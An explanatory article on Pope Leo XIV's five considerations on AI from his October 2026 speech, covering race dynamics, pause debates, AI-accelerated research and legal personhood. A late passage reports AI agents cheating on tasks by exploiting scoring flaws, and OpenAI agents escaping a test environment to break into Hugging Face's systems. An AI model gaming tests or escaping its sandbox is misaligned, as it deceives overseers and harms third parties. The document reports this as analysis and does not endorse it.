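# Pope Leo XIV's Five Considerations for AI Scientists, October 2026

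## The meeting, the speech and the encyclical behind it

On Friday 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV, the head of the Catholic Church, spoke to a group of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers in the Consistory Hall of the Apostolic Palace at the Vatican. He presented five considerations about how people should develop, use and govern AI. The speech is little more than a page long. It draws on *Magnifica humanitas* ("Magnificent humanity"), a much longer encyclical on AI that Leo had published in May. An encyclical is a formal teaching letter from a pope, and Leo cites this one by paragraph number under each consideration.

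The researchers had come for a meeting called "The Future of AI: A Dialogue Between the Vatican and the Scientific World". According to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute organised it. The few known participants were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook; Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who chairs the Future of Life Institute; and members of the Inter-Dicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a Vatican body that brings together several of the Church's central departments, or dicasteries.

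The Associated Press describes the Academy as the Vatican's bioethics think tank in *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026), which ran in Newsday. John Paul II founded the Academy in 1994, and for most of its history it has dealt with issues such as abortion, euthanasia and the use of embryos. Its work on AI is more recent and includes the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a short statement of principles that it launched in 2020 and that Microsoft and IBM were among the first to sign. Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, the Academy's president, told a conference in May 2026 that the current debate strongly confirms the Rome Call, according to the Rome Call's *AI cannot decide on its own what is right and human* (2026). The October meeting closely fits the advice Leo gave Pegoraro when he became president, which was to keep the Academy talking with experts from many disciplines about threats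 to human life and its quality, according to the National Catholic Register's *Pontifical Academy for Life Will Address Tech Advances, Including AI*.

The Future of Life Institute is a secular non-profit that Tegmark and others founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from advanced technology, especially AI. It became widely known in March 2023, when it asked laboratories in an open letter to stop training their most powerful models for six months.

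A Church body that grew up around medical ethics and a campaign group that fears people will lose control of their machines are unlikely partners. Pegoraro explains in Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI* that scientists, institutions and the Church start from different points of view but share the question of how to keep AI at the service of people. The Institute's interest is partly practical, since Tegmark thinks the Vatican's moral leadership could help change the course of AI development. The Institute had also prepared for such a partnership. Its faith liaison for the United States, Brian Boyd, teaches Catholic social teaching at a seminary, according to an article in The Verge (2026) on reactions to the encyclical.

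The two sides' concerns overlap only in part. Russell came to warn that machines might kill everyone. Leo's considerations deal mostly with people whom AI harms or leaves out in more ordinary ways. He comes closest to Russell's fear in a sentence that ranks a reliable system above an extraordinarily powerful one that nobody can adequately predict or control. His tone is also calmer. CNA's *Pope says concerns about AI 'should be taken seriously'* (2026) reports that a month before the meeting he told reporters that people should take worries about AI seriously but that he was not in "panic mode".

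### How the speech runs

The Vatican's Italian text of the speech, Leo XIV's *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), begins with a blessing and a welcome. Leo tells his visitors that they have come from many countries with very different questions, but seem to him to share a certain unease about the development of AI. He then includes himself, saying that we recognise the direction we ought to take but not enough is happening to move us along it. He makes this complaint mildly and names nobody. It prepares for the fifth consideration, at the end of the speech, which is entirely about the gap between knowing and doing.

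He next turns to his predecessor. Pope Francis, addressing the leaders of the G7 group of large democracies on 14 June 2024, had called AI an instrument both fascinating and fearsome, and had insisted that nobody should ever leave to a machine the choice to take a human life. Leo finds those words more timely than ever. He adds that he tried to treat such questions in greater depth in the encyclical, and then he puts forward his five points, which come to this:

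1. The future of AI is not predetermined, because it depends on the choices people make.
2. Machines are tools, not persons.
3. People must never delegate certain decisions, and those that affect life, freedom or the use of force must stay under human oversight.
4. Intelligent technologies must serve the common good.
5. People already know many of the right ethical principles, and what they now lack is institutions, international ones especially, that can put them into practice.

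Leo opens each of the first four considerations with its thesis in one plain sentence, then gives a reason or an example. He introduces the last with "finally" instead of a number and calls it a challenge, perhaps the most urgent of all, so it reads more like a comment on what has become of the other four than like a fifth principle.

The references to *Magnifica humanitas* run through the speech as follows.

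| Consideration | Paragraphs cited | What Leo takes from them |
|---|---|---|
| First: the future is open | nn. 97, 104 | The responsibility to guide, change and, where necessary, refuse applications of AI |
| Second: tools, not persons | n. 99 | A quotation on what AI systems lack, such as a body, joy and pain |
| Third: decisions never to delegate | nn. 110, 198–200 | The word "disarmed" (n. 110); the demand for effective human oversight (nn. 198–200) |
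| Fourth: the common good | nn. 71–72, 161 | A quotation on access to the benefits of innovation (n. 161); the fair sharing of progress (nn. 71–72) |
| Fifth: institutions | n. 64 | The need for international bodies that can protect the global common good |

Leo quotes the encyclical directly from only three of these eleven paragraphs, nn. 99, 110 and 161. For the rest he writes "cf." and restates the point in new words, so readers have to check the encyclical to see how far it supports the speech. Some of the most pointed sentences in the speech have no reference, including the warning against giving AI systems rights or legal personhood (the status of being able to hold rights and duties in law), the remark about reliable and powerful systems, and an appeal for the states due to meet in Geneva in November to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. These ideas may well have roots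 in the encyclical, but they are the most likely places to find what Leo added in October.

The Vatican issued the speech in Italian, English and Spanish, and the versions differ in one important way. In English, the third consideration begins with a person "placed on a target list", which will probably make readers think of an air strike. The Italian refers to a list of suspects, which will probably make readers think of a police file. The Spanish text in InfoVaticana's *León XIV advierte sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) also refers to a list of suspects.

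### *Magnifica humanitas*

Leo XIV signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, and presented it ten days later in the Vatican's New Synod Hall, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). He chose the date deliberately. In *Rerum novarum* (1891), Leo XIII addressed the condition of industrial workers. He defended private property against the socialists of his day, but he also argued for a just wage, workers' right to form associations and the state's duty to protect the poor. Catholics consider that letter the beginning of modern Catholic social teaching, the Church's principles on society, economics and politics. Two days after his election in May 2025, Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had taken his name mainly because of that letter, and he mentioned AI in the same speech.

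Fox News' *Pope warns AI must be 'disarmed' to protect humanity* reports his more recent argument that people today face a change similar in size to the Industrial Revolution, with perhaps greater consequences. The parallel is looser in timing. Leo XIII was responding to an established change, since by 1891 factories had been shaping European cities for two or three generations. Leo XIV is writing while AI is still changing from month to month, which leaves him more room to claim that people can choose where it goes.

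Leo XIV (2026) subtitled *Magnifica Humanitas* "on safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". This wording makes the human person the topic and AI the setting. Sister Susan Francois, a leader of a congregation of American nuns, similarly told The Verge that the document is not about AI.

Leo said at the presentation that the letter came from listening, AsiaNews' *Leo XIV* (2026) reported. He had heard from parents and teachers who feared for the young, among others. Troubling accounts of misused algorithms and of people losing control over critical areas of life also moved him to write, according to a later Vatican message that the Holy See Press Office (2026) released in July. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, also spoke at the presentation. In *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2026) thanked him by name and accepted his invitation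 to "walk together", although the encyclical is hard on AI companies.

The encyclical has five chapters, and Omnes' *«Magnifica humanitas». Full text of the first encyclical of Leo XIV* (2026) gives a reading time of 132 minutes. Leo draws on Plato, Beethoven and a Tolkien character, as Agence France-Presse noted in New Era's *Pope urges 'disarming' of AI in major manifesto*. In the speech, he cites widely separated paragraphs of the encyclical. Those on international institutions and the sharing of goods come early (nn. 64 and 71–72), followed by those on AI itself (nn. 97–110), justice and access to innovation (n. 161), and force and human control (near n. 200). The speech partly reverses this order, starting with the technology and ending with the general principles.

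### The principles the considerations rely on

Catholic social teaching has a few technical terms, which Leo mostly uses in the speech without explanation. The most basic is human dignity, which in the encyclical means the worth that every person has simply by existing. People don't earn it, so they can't lose it by being unproductive, ill or guilty of a crime. The second and third considerations both rely on this idea. In the second, Leo reserves the standing of a person for human beings, and in the third he objects when an official or a system treats someone as a mere entry in a database.

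The common good is the set of social conditions, such as working courts, clean water and public trust, that let people and groups reach their fulfilment more fully and more easily. These conditions have to be there for everyone, so a policy that made most people richer by abandoning a minority would fail the common good even though it raised the total of individual benefits. Leo names the common good in the fourth consideration and extends it to the whole world in the fifth.

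The principle of the universal destination of goods holds that the goods of the earth are meant for everyone, and that private property, though legitimate, is subordinate to that purpose. An owner therefore has duties as well as rights. It is fair to ask whether an algorithm or a trained AI model counts as such a good, and much of the fourth consideration depends on the answer.

Solidarity, which Leo also invokes in the fourth consideration, is a firm commitment to the good of others that follows from people's dependence on one another. It has to show in how people share burdens and benefits, so sympathy alone is not enough.

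Another principle is subsidiarity, which holds that decisions belong with the smallest or most local body able to take them well. Pius XI gave it its classic statement in 1931, when states were absorbing more and more of social life. Leo's fifth consideration asks for international institutions. Despite the apparent tension, these are compatible with subsidiarity if some problems are too big for any one country to handle well. But the principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to move a decision to a higher level.

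### What authority the speech has

For Catholics, the answer depends on the kind of text. The Second Vatican Council, in *Lumen gentium* (1964), asked the faithful to give religious assent to a pope's teaching even when he does not define it as infallible. It told them to judge how firmly he means something by the character of the document, how often he repeats the teaching and his manner of speaking. An encyclical is among the highest forms of papal document (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and a speech to a group of visitors ranks well below it.

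The paragraph references narrow that distance, since a Catholic who disputes the second consideration is also disputing n. 99 of an encyclical. Sentences without a reference carry less authority. Repetition also narrows the distance. On 2 December, Leo urged winners of the Nobel Peace Prize to help make AI "an instrument of peace", according to the Catholic Standard's *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates*. The practical proposals have a further limit. The Vatican's doctrinal office conceded in 1990 that when popes and bishops judge what to do in particular circumstances, their documents may contain mistakes. A Catholic could accept everything Leo teaches about human dignity and still think, say, that a weapons treaty is the wrong way to protect it.

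People outside the Church have no obligation to agree with the speech, and Leo does not ask them to. To these readers, his considerations are only as strong as the arguments behind them. At the presentation in May, he said that the Church has no technical answers and does not want to push the experts aside. It brings "a wisdom concerning the human", in the words given in the Vatican's *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed* (2026). The considerations still have a wide reach, because a pope leads some 1.4 billion Catholics and has diplomats at the United Nations. People in the technology industry and in universities told Fortune (2026) that the encyclical would probably become a point of reference for policymakers and researchers.

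The economist Daron Acemoglu, among other secular readers, has already argued with the encyclical as he would with any other contribution to economic policy. In *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI* (2026), he welcomed Leo's entry into a debate in which, he thinks, almost nobody asks what AI is for. But he complained that moral appeals are not enough without measures such as antitrust enforcement, rules for autonomous weapons and public investment. In the fifth consideration, four months later, Leo goes some way towards meeting this complaint, at least by admitting that principles do not apply themselves.

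### How the press reported it

News reports gave different impressions of the speech. Catholic Culture listed all five considerations in order and quoted each. The Associated Press led with the fifth, and its headline in Newsday called the need for an institutional framework the "most urgent" challenge. The Italian text qualifies this with *forse* ("perhaps"), which the agency left out.

Agence France-Presse led with the second consideration in a report published by Noovo Info as *Les agents d'IA sont «des outils, pas des personnes»* (2026). According to its opening sentence, Leo held that responsibility for what AI agents do must clearly fall on their human creators. That goes further than his words. He warned that rights for machines could obscure human responsibility and leave injured people facing "a faceless entity", but he did not settle whether the responsible human is the developer,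 the company deploying the system or the user. InfoVaticana also took its headline from the second consideration, but mentioned the ban on autonomous weapons in its first paragraph.

Later in its report, the Associated Press highlighted Leo's insistence that the future of AI is still open, and explained that much would depend on the choices developers and political leaders make today. In the speech, Leo says only that "we" make these choices.

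## The first consideration: AI's future depends on human choices

Everything in the first consideration depends on that "we". Leo XIV moves from the fact that people make AI to a duty to steer it. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. Human beings develop AI.
2. So its future depends on the choices human beings make.
3. People are responsible for what depends on their choices.
4. So people are responsible for guiding, changing and sometimes refusing the uses of AI.

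Leo leaves the third step unstated, and few readers would dispute it. The move from the first step to the second is weaker, because people can together cause something that none of them chose. In a traffic jam, for example, each driver decides when to leave home, and the jam results from all their decisions combined. If AI development works the same way, human beings do all of it but nobody directs it. The most serious objections to the first consideration are versions of this point.

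Leo speaks only of refusing applications of AI. A city can refuse to let its police use live facial recognition and still welcome similar software in its hospitals. Tegmark and Russell want to go further and refuse to build a whole class of system. Leo neither calls for that here nor rules it out.

For this conclusion he cites nn. 97 and 104 of the encyclical, and n. 104 also denies that AI is morally neutral. Three paragraphs that he does not cite under this heading add to the argument. In n. 98 he describes AI systems as "cultivated" more than "built", which complicates the first step. An engineer who builds a bridge specifies every part of it. The developer of a large language model chooses the design, the data and the goal of training, then runs a process that adjusts billions of numerical settings, and afterwards has to test the result to find out what it can do. People make AI in this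 looser sense. They are still responsible for it, much as a dog breeder is responsible for an animal whose temperament he did not design, but they are responsible mainly for deciding whether to train a system, how thoroughly to test it and whether to release it.

In n. 106 of the letter, Leo accepts that a slower pace can be the responsible choice. This goes further than the speech, because pace concerns the development of AI as well as its uses. But "can" leaves open when slowing down is right and who should do it. He returns to human responsibility for the direction of technology in n. 238.

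### What AI should serve

Leo then tells the researchers that the decisive question is what AI should serve, not simply what it can do. The Italian verb, *servire*, can mean either to serve someone or to be useful for something, so he is asking both whom AI should benefit and what it should be for.

Five weeks earlier, Leo XIV (2026) had already argued in *To the Members of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences* that technological progress is "never simply a technical matter", because every technology reflects some idea of the human person and of the society its makers want. For example, if designers train a news app to keep people reading for as long as possible, they have decided its purpose, even if nobody at the company ever discussed it. Leo wants people to discuss that purpose openly before the system is in use.

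People need to know what a system can do before they can decide what it should be for. A hospital that wants software to read scans, for example, needs to know how often the software misses a tumour. Leo allows for this by saying "not simply". He objects to developers and governments who ask only what a system can do.

Pope Leo warns that people who regard the development of AI merely as a race to win risk looking only at the finish line and forgetting those left behind. He names nobody, but many people talk about AI this way. In February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and that July the United States government called its AI plan *Winning the Race*.

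Researchers like Russell usually object to a race for another reason, that competitors who fear losing will skip safety checks. Leo addresses this worry in his next sentence, where he ranks reliability above power that nobody can adequately predict or control. The word "adequately" is important because a rule that demanded full prediction would forbid almost every important invention. Nobody predicted all the consequences of the printing press, for example. Control is the more practical test, since it depends on whether someone could stop the system or undo what it has done. A failure of control does more harm when the system is more powerful, so power doesn't make up for unreliability.

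### Technological determinism

Some scholars have held that technology follows its own course and society has to adapt to it, a view called technological determinism. The economist Robert Heilbroner defended a mild form of it in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He pointed out that inventors often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, and that hardly anyone leaps far ahead of existing knowledge. AI seems to fit this pattern, since several laboratories have built systems with similar abilities within months of one another. If any one of them had stayed out, another would probably have built much the same systems a little later.

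Historians and sociologists have replied that such a course looks fixed only in retrospect. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker studied the early bicycle. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled model because it was fast and daring, while many women and older riders wanted a machine that would not throw them over the handlebars. Makers sold many competing designs for years before the low bicycle, which now seems the obvious choice, became standard. By analogy, the fact that someone was going to build powerful language models doesn't determine whether schools use them as tutors or police forces use them as informers.

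Heilbroner limited his claim in a way that helps Leo's argument. He thought determinism was mainly a problem of a particular period, when societies had released the forces of technical change but had only rudimentary means of guiding them. On this account, technology seems to run by itself when institutions are weak, which is close to Leo's complaint in the fifth consideration.

David Collingridge identified a harder problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built businesses, laws and habits around it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. The future may therefore be open in principle, but people may have only a short time to shape it. This is a good reason for Leo to speak early, but also a reason to doubt that he or anyone else yet knows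 exactly which applications to refuse.

### The race as a game

Competition gives the determinist a stronger argument, which does not require technology to have an inner logic. Competition may leave developers as a group with no real choice, even if each developer is completely free.

A simple game with two developers illustrates this. Each developer either races or shows restraint by testing longer and releasing later. The scores are invented, and only their order matters. If both show restraint, each scores 3. If both race, each scores 2, because they share the market but take on more risk. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 1.

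| One developer's score | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| If it restrains | 3 | 1 |
| If it races | 4 | 2 |
| If it races and pays a penalty of 2 | 2 | 0 |

A developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival restrains itself, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. So both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both restrained themselves. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Telling either developer that its choices are free, or that it ought to be more responsible, doesn't change these numbers.

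An enforced penalty does change them. If someone takes 2 points from any developer that races, racing alone brings 2 instead of 4, and racing against a racing rival brings 0 instead of 2. Restraint is now the better choice whether the rival holds back (3 against 2) or races (1 against 0). But if the enforcer catches only some offenders, the expected penalty is 2 multiplied by the chance of being caught. This must exceed 1 to change the decision, so the enforcer must catch racers more than half the time. The fifth consideration covers who could do so.

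Repetition can also encourage restraint, even without an enforcer. Suppose the two developers face the same choice repeatedly, and each will hold back only until the other races. Racing then gains a developer 1 point once and loses it 1 point in every later round, so a developer that cares enough about the later rounds will hold back. But this stops working if the developers believe that the first to build some very powerful system wins for good, because then they expect no later rounds. Leo criticises the picture of a finish line for making people forget the poor, and believing in one also removes one of the ordinary reasons for rivals to cooperate.

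Russell's statement at the October meeting is partly about the scores. Catholic Culture quotes him as saying that the leading developers are on a path intended to produce superhuman machines, and admit that success would bring "a good chance that every human being will die". If that is right, the 4 for racing alone is too high, because the winner could die too. If the true figure were 2.5, for example, a developer should restrain itself when its rival does, since 3 is more than 2.5, but should still race when its rival races, since 2 is more than 1. The dilemma would then become a problem of trust, and two developers who both believe Russell could still race because neither is sure the other will restrain itself.

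Persuasion matters more in this second game than in the first, which may be why scientists went to a pope. Tegmark hopes for moral leadership from the Vatican, and in his statement he cited chief executives who have predicted that AI will be in charge instead of humans. The Vatican reported that Olah of Anthropic had acknowledged at the encyclical's launch that AI would need constant dialogue and collaboration to move in the right direction. A moral authority cannot fine a company, but it can make restraint more respectable and give each side some reason to expect restraint from the other.

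Leo thinks there is time for this. Flying home from France on 28 September 2026, he told journalists that he was not in panic mode and that the Vatican was promoting dialogue and study so that AI would not reach a point where it could destroy humanity "or remove humanity from the conversation", according to The Dialog's *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real* (2026). He was relatively optimistic that this could succeed. So he takes the possibility of extinction seriously, though he leaves it out of the speech. His calm also fits the first consideration, since there is little point in asking people to choose if they are too panicked or fatalistic to believe they can.

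Given the game, Leo's claim still holds, but in a weaker form. The future of AI is open, but much of the choice belongs to people acting together. Telling a researcher that the future depends on "our" choices is true in roughly the same way as telling a driver that traffic depends on "our" choices, since one driver alone can do little to change it.

### Technologies that people have restrained

Competition does not always defeat restraint. Tegmark gave human cloning as an example at an earlier Vatican forum on AI, in October 2024. In remarks that the Diocese of Scranton published, he said that people could have made a great deal of money from it, but the Church opposed it and it is now illegal everywhere. He exaggerated the legal position a little, since the United States had no federal ban when he spoke and the United Nations' 2005 declaration against cloning is not binding. The profits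 are also doubtful, because attempts to clone animals fail far more often than they succeed and few parents want a cloned child. Still, nobody is known to have produced a cloned human being since scientists announced the cloned sheep Dolly in 1997.

Restraint on editing human embryos has been a little less secure. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had helped create the first gene-edited babies. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. One determined person was able to break the norm, which survived partly because a state punished him.

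In 1974 a group of molecular biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. The pause held until the following year, when scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules. This is perhaps the closest precedent for the slower pace of n. 106. But the field was small, most of its money came from public bodies that could attach conditions, and no company stood to lose a market by waiting a few months.

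The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a better match for the game, because a great deal of money was at stake. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. They also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that refused to join would lose customers and supplies. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Chemical companies also developed substitutes, so the phase-out cost them less than they had feared.

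Other attempts failed. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council, a general council of the Church, forbade the use of crossbows against Christians, but Christian armies went on using them for centuries, even though the Church had far more moral authority then than it has now. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then expanded a huge secret germ weapons programme, which it could do because the treaty provided no inspections. The most direct precedent is the Future of Life Institute's own letter of March 2023. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading laboratory stopped.

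Restraint has lasted best where it required little sacrifice, where others could see a breach, or where someone punished breaches. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, largely fails the first condition and may not meet the second. Many proposals for detecting a dangerous training run rely on the amount of computation it needs. But most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations each to train, according to a statement by its co-founder Sam McCandlish in 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). California's law on frontier models uses 10^26 as its threshold, so an inspector who looked only for runs above it would miss many important ones.

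These precedents show that people sometimes refuse a profitable or powerful technology. They are much weaker evidence that developers will do so because a respected person asks them to.

### The case against slowing down

Some people think that slowing down would itself be irresponsible. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. Leo accepts part of the premise. In September, before turning to the risks, he told the Academy of Sciences that AI and related tools may improve the diagnosis and treatment of disease and strengthen food and energy systems. If a treatment arrives a year later because laboratories paused for a year, people who needed it during that year will have died, and anyone who recommends a slower pace should take those deaths into account.

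Whether the benefits outweigh the danger depends on how large the danger is and on whether a pause reduces it. The case for delaying a narrow medical tool that doctors can check and switch off is weak. The case is much stronger for a general system that nobody can reliably control, since an irreversible disaster would also prevent the later benefits. Russell wants developers to pursue other paths, towards systems guaranteed to remain under control and to further human interests. He does not propose giving up the benefits, but nobody knows whether those paths would produce the same medicines as quickly.

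In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued on more technical grounds that a pause would also slow safety researchers, because they learn by working with the newest models. Chips and ideas would accumulate during the pause, and capabilities might jump when it ended. Less careful countries might also continue development. This last scenario corresponds to the first row of the table, where a developer that restrains itself alone scores 1 and everyone else lives in a world run by the developer that didn't.

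These are good objections to a pause that binds only some developers or ends on a fixed date. They are weaker against a pause that ends when safety work reaches a stated goal, which is the kind Tegmark requested in 2024. McLellan reports that Tegmark wanted the Church to advocate a pause on artificial general intelligence, a form of AI that surpasses human abilities across many tasks, at least until someone works out how to control it. That pause might be very long, and Belrose's worry about safety research would apply throughout.

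The claim that slowing down is impossible needs more suspicion, because the people who make it are sometimes the people who could slow down. If each laboratory continues because it is sure the others will, the forecast helps to make itself true. It is also possible to be very gloomy about AI without being a determinist. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects that very rapid progress would probably kill everyone, and yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, insists that outsiders could stop the laboratories and that the laboratories could choose to stop. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still.)

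### How much time there is to choose

METR, an independent group that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that public models now reach up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow a hundredfold during two years of treaty negotiations. This is only an extrapolation, but it gives some idea of how quickly Collingridge's early period could end.

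Progress is uneven. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models intensively on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Training is harder when success depends on judgement, as it does in answering Leo's question about what AI should serve.

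The greatest threat to the first consideration is that AI could speed up its own development, leaving people less and less time to decide anything. METR investigated this at Anthropic and estimated that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the gain to AI's help with research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She also judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration set in its own safety policy. In a securities filing earlier that week, the company had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

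Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, was surprised by how much research AI already does and now expects full automation sooner. But he calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable" because researchers, human or artificial, need computing power for their experiments, and a shortage of it may hold them back. Governments can also count and restrict chips, so a bottleneck in computing power would leave people a means of control.

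The METR investigation also shows the effects of the race between AI developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That reason may well be sincere, but the redactions leave the public, and any government without special access, to make the choices Leo describes without much of the best evidence.

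Some developers are now looking for ways to coordinate on the pace of AI development. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his company's progress on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. He proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on this measure, and that none cross a limit until it has become better at understanding and monitoring what its models do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing his company's own figures. He wrote that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but he also saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a laboratory could stay under the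 limit and still make its models far more capable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for coordination on the pace of development (Anthropic, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*).

In terms of the game, this exchange makes each side's behaviour easier for the other to see, which is necessary for trust and more than the 2023 letter achieved. But it is still only a proposal and a friendly answer, with no penalty for racing, and two companies cannot bind the others.

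On reliability, the security company Gray Swan tests how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even the lowest rate would mean about eight cheats per thousand tasks if it held outside the tests. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the concern that the same behavior would do more damage where more is at stake. This has already happened once. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according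 to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

That is a fair example of a powerful system whose consequences its developer did not adequately control. But the variation in results also supports Leo's point. The model that cheated least is one of the most capable in the world, so developers do not have to give up capability to get reliability, at least of this kind. Among Google's own models, the cheating rate was 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A nearly eightfold difference within one company is hard to explain as a fixed property of the technology.

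## The second consideration: machines are tools, not persons

Leo XIV wants the law to continue treating software as something that cannot owe money. Hugging Face, for example, cannot sue the AI agents that broke into its systems in July. It can only pursue OpenAI, which was running them.

Leo XIV gives two reasons for calling machines tools and not persons. The first, for which he quotes n. 99 of the encyclical, is that AI systems do not have experiences or a body, feel joy or pain, mature in relationships, or know from the inside what love, work, friendship and responsibility mean. The second is that granting them rights or legal personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility", as Catholic Culture quotes him in English, and leaving people who are harmed to confront a faceless entity.

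Leo's claim that AI feels nothing and his claim that it should have no legal personhood need separate arguments, though he may seem to infer the second from the first because these sentences come one after the other. Legal personhood does not require feeling. A company feels nothing, yet it can own a building, sign a contract and appear in court, and the Church's canon law treats every parish as a juridic person. Feeling is also not enough for legal personhood, since a dog feels pain and most legal systems treat it as property. If a scientist proved that a chatbot suffers, legislators would still have to decide whether it should be able to hold a bank account.

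### What "tool" means

Leo's claim in the speech that machines are tools does not contradict his statement in the encyclical that technology is "not simply a tool" (n. 92). The speech's point is that a machine is not a person, while the encyclical, which also denies that AI is morally neutral (n. 104), rejects the idea that a machine is good or bad only according to who uses it.

The political theorist Langdon Winner gave a good example in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester so large and expensive that only big farms could use it. Within about a decade, the number of tomato growers in the state fell from roughly 4,000 to 600. The harvester was clearly not a person, but it didn't have to be misused to have this effect, because its size and price already favoured big farms over small ones.

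In the introduction to the *Encyclical Letter Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Leo XIV similarly writes that technology "takes on the characteristics of those who devise, finance, regulate, and use it". Rev's transcript of the launch, *Pope Leo XIV on AI*, records one speaker saying that today's technologies are tools that "bear moral architectures". In 2025 remarks that *Pope Leo XIV* reproduces, Leo said that tools get much of their ethical force from the intentions of the people who wield them. That left room for the makers' intentions, to which he now gives a little more weight.

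By calling AI a tool that is not neutral, Leo keeps both developers and users responsible for the harm it does. If AI were a neutral tool, developers could blame every harm on users, and if it were a person, both could blame the machine.

Developers also decide how much a tool resembles a person. In January, Leo criticised "overly affectionate" chatbots and warned that systems that simulate consciousness, empathy and friendship intrude on human relationships, according to the Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution*. A company that trains a chatbot to tell a lonely teenager that it missed her has chosen how she will be treated, whether or not the chatbot feels anything.

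### The view of mind behind n. 99

The phrase "a tool, not a person" already appeared in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence that two Vatican departments issued under Pope Francis. The note also gives the fullest account of the view of mind that n. 99 seems to rely on.

It begins with the word "intelligence". AI researchers usually define intelligence by performance. In the Turing test, for example, a machine counts as intelligent if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human being's. The note objects that this measures outputs and ignores how they come about. It argues that human intelligence belongs to the whole person. It follows the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who distinguished reasoning step by step (*ratio*) from grasping directly that something is true (*intellectus*). A student can use *ratio* to check every line of a proof and only later,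 through *intellectus*, see why the theorem has to be true.

The drafters then add the body and other people. They hold that body and soul form a single nature, so human understanding grows out of illness, embraces, arguments and sunsets. An AI system has data about such things but has not lived through them. They conclude that it can perform sophisticated tasks but cannot think, and that only a human being can be a moral agent, someone who chooses freely and accepts the consequences. (Leo returns to "artificial moral agents" in n. 198, on war.)

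The Vatican also warns that comparing AI too closely with human intelligence could lead people to value one another by the work they can do, contrary to the principle of human dignity. If worth depended on performance, a capable enough machine would be worth more than a person who is old and sick.

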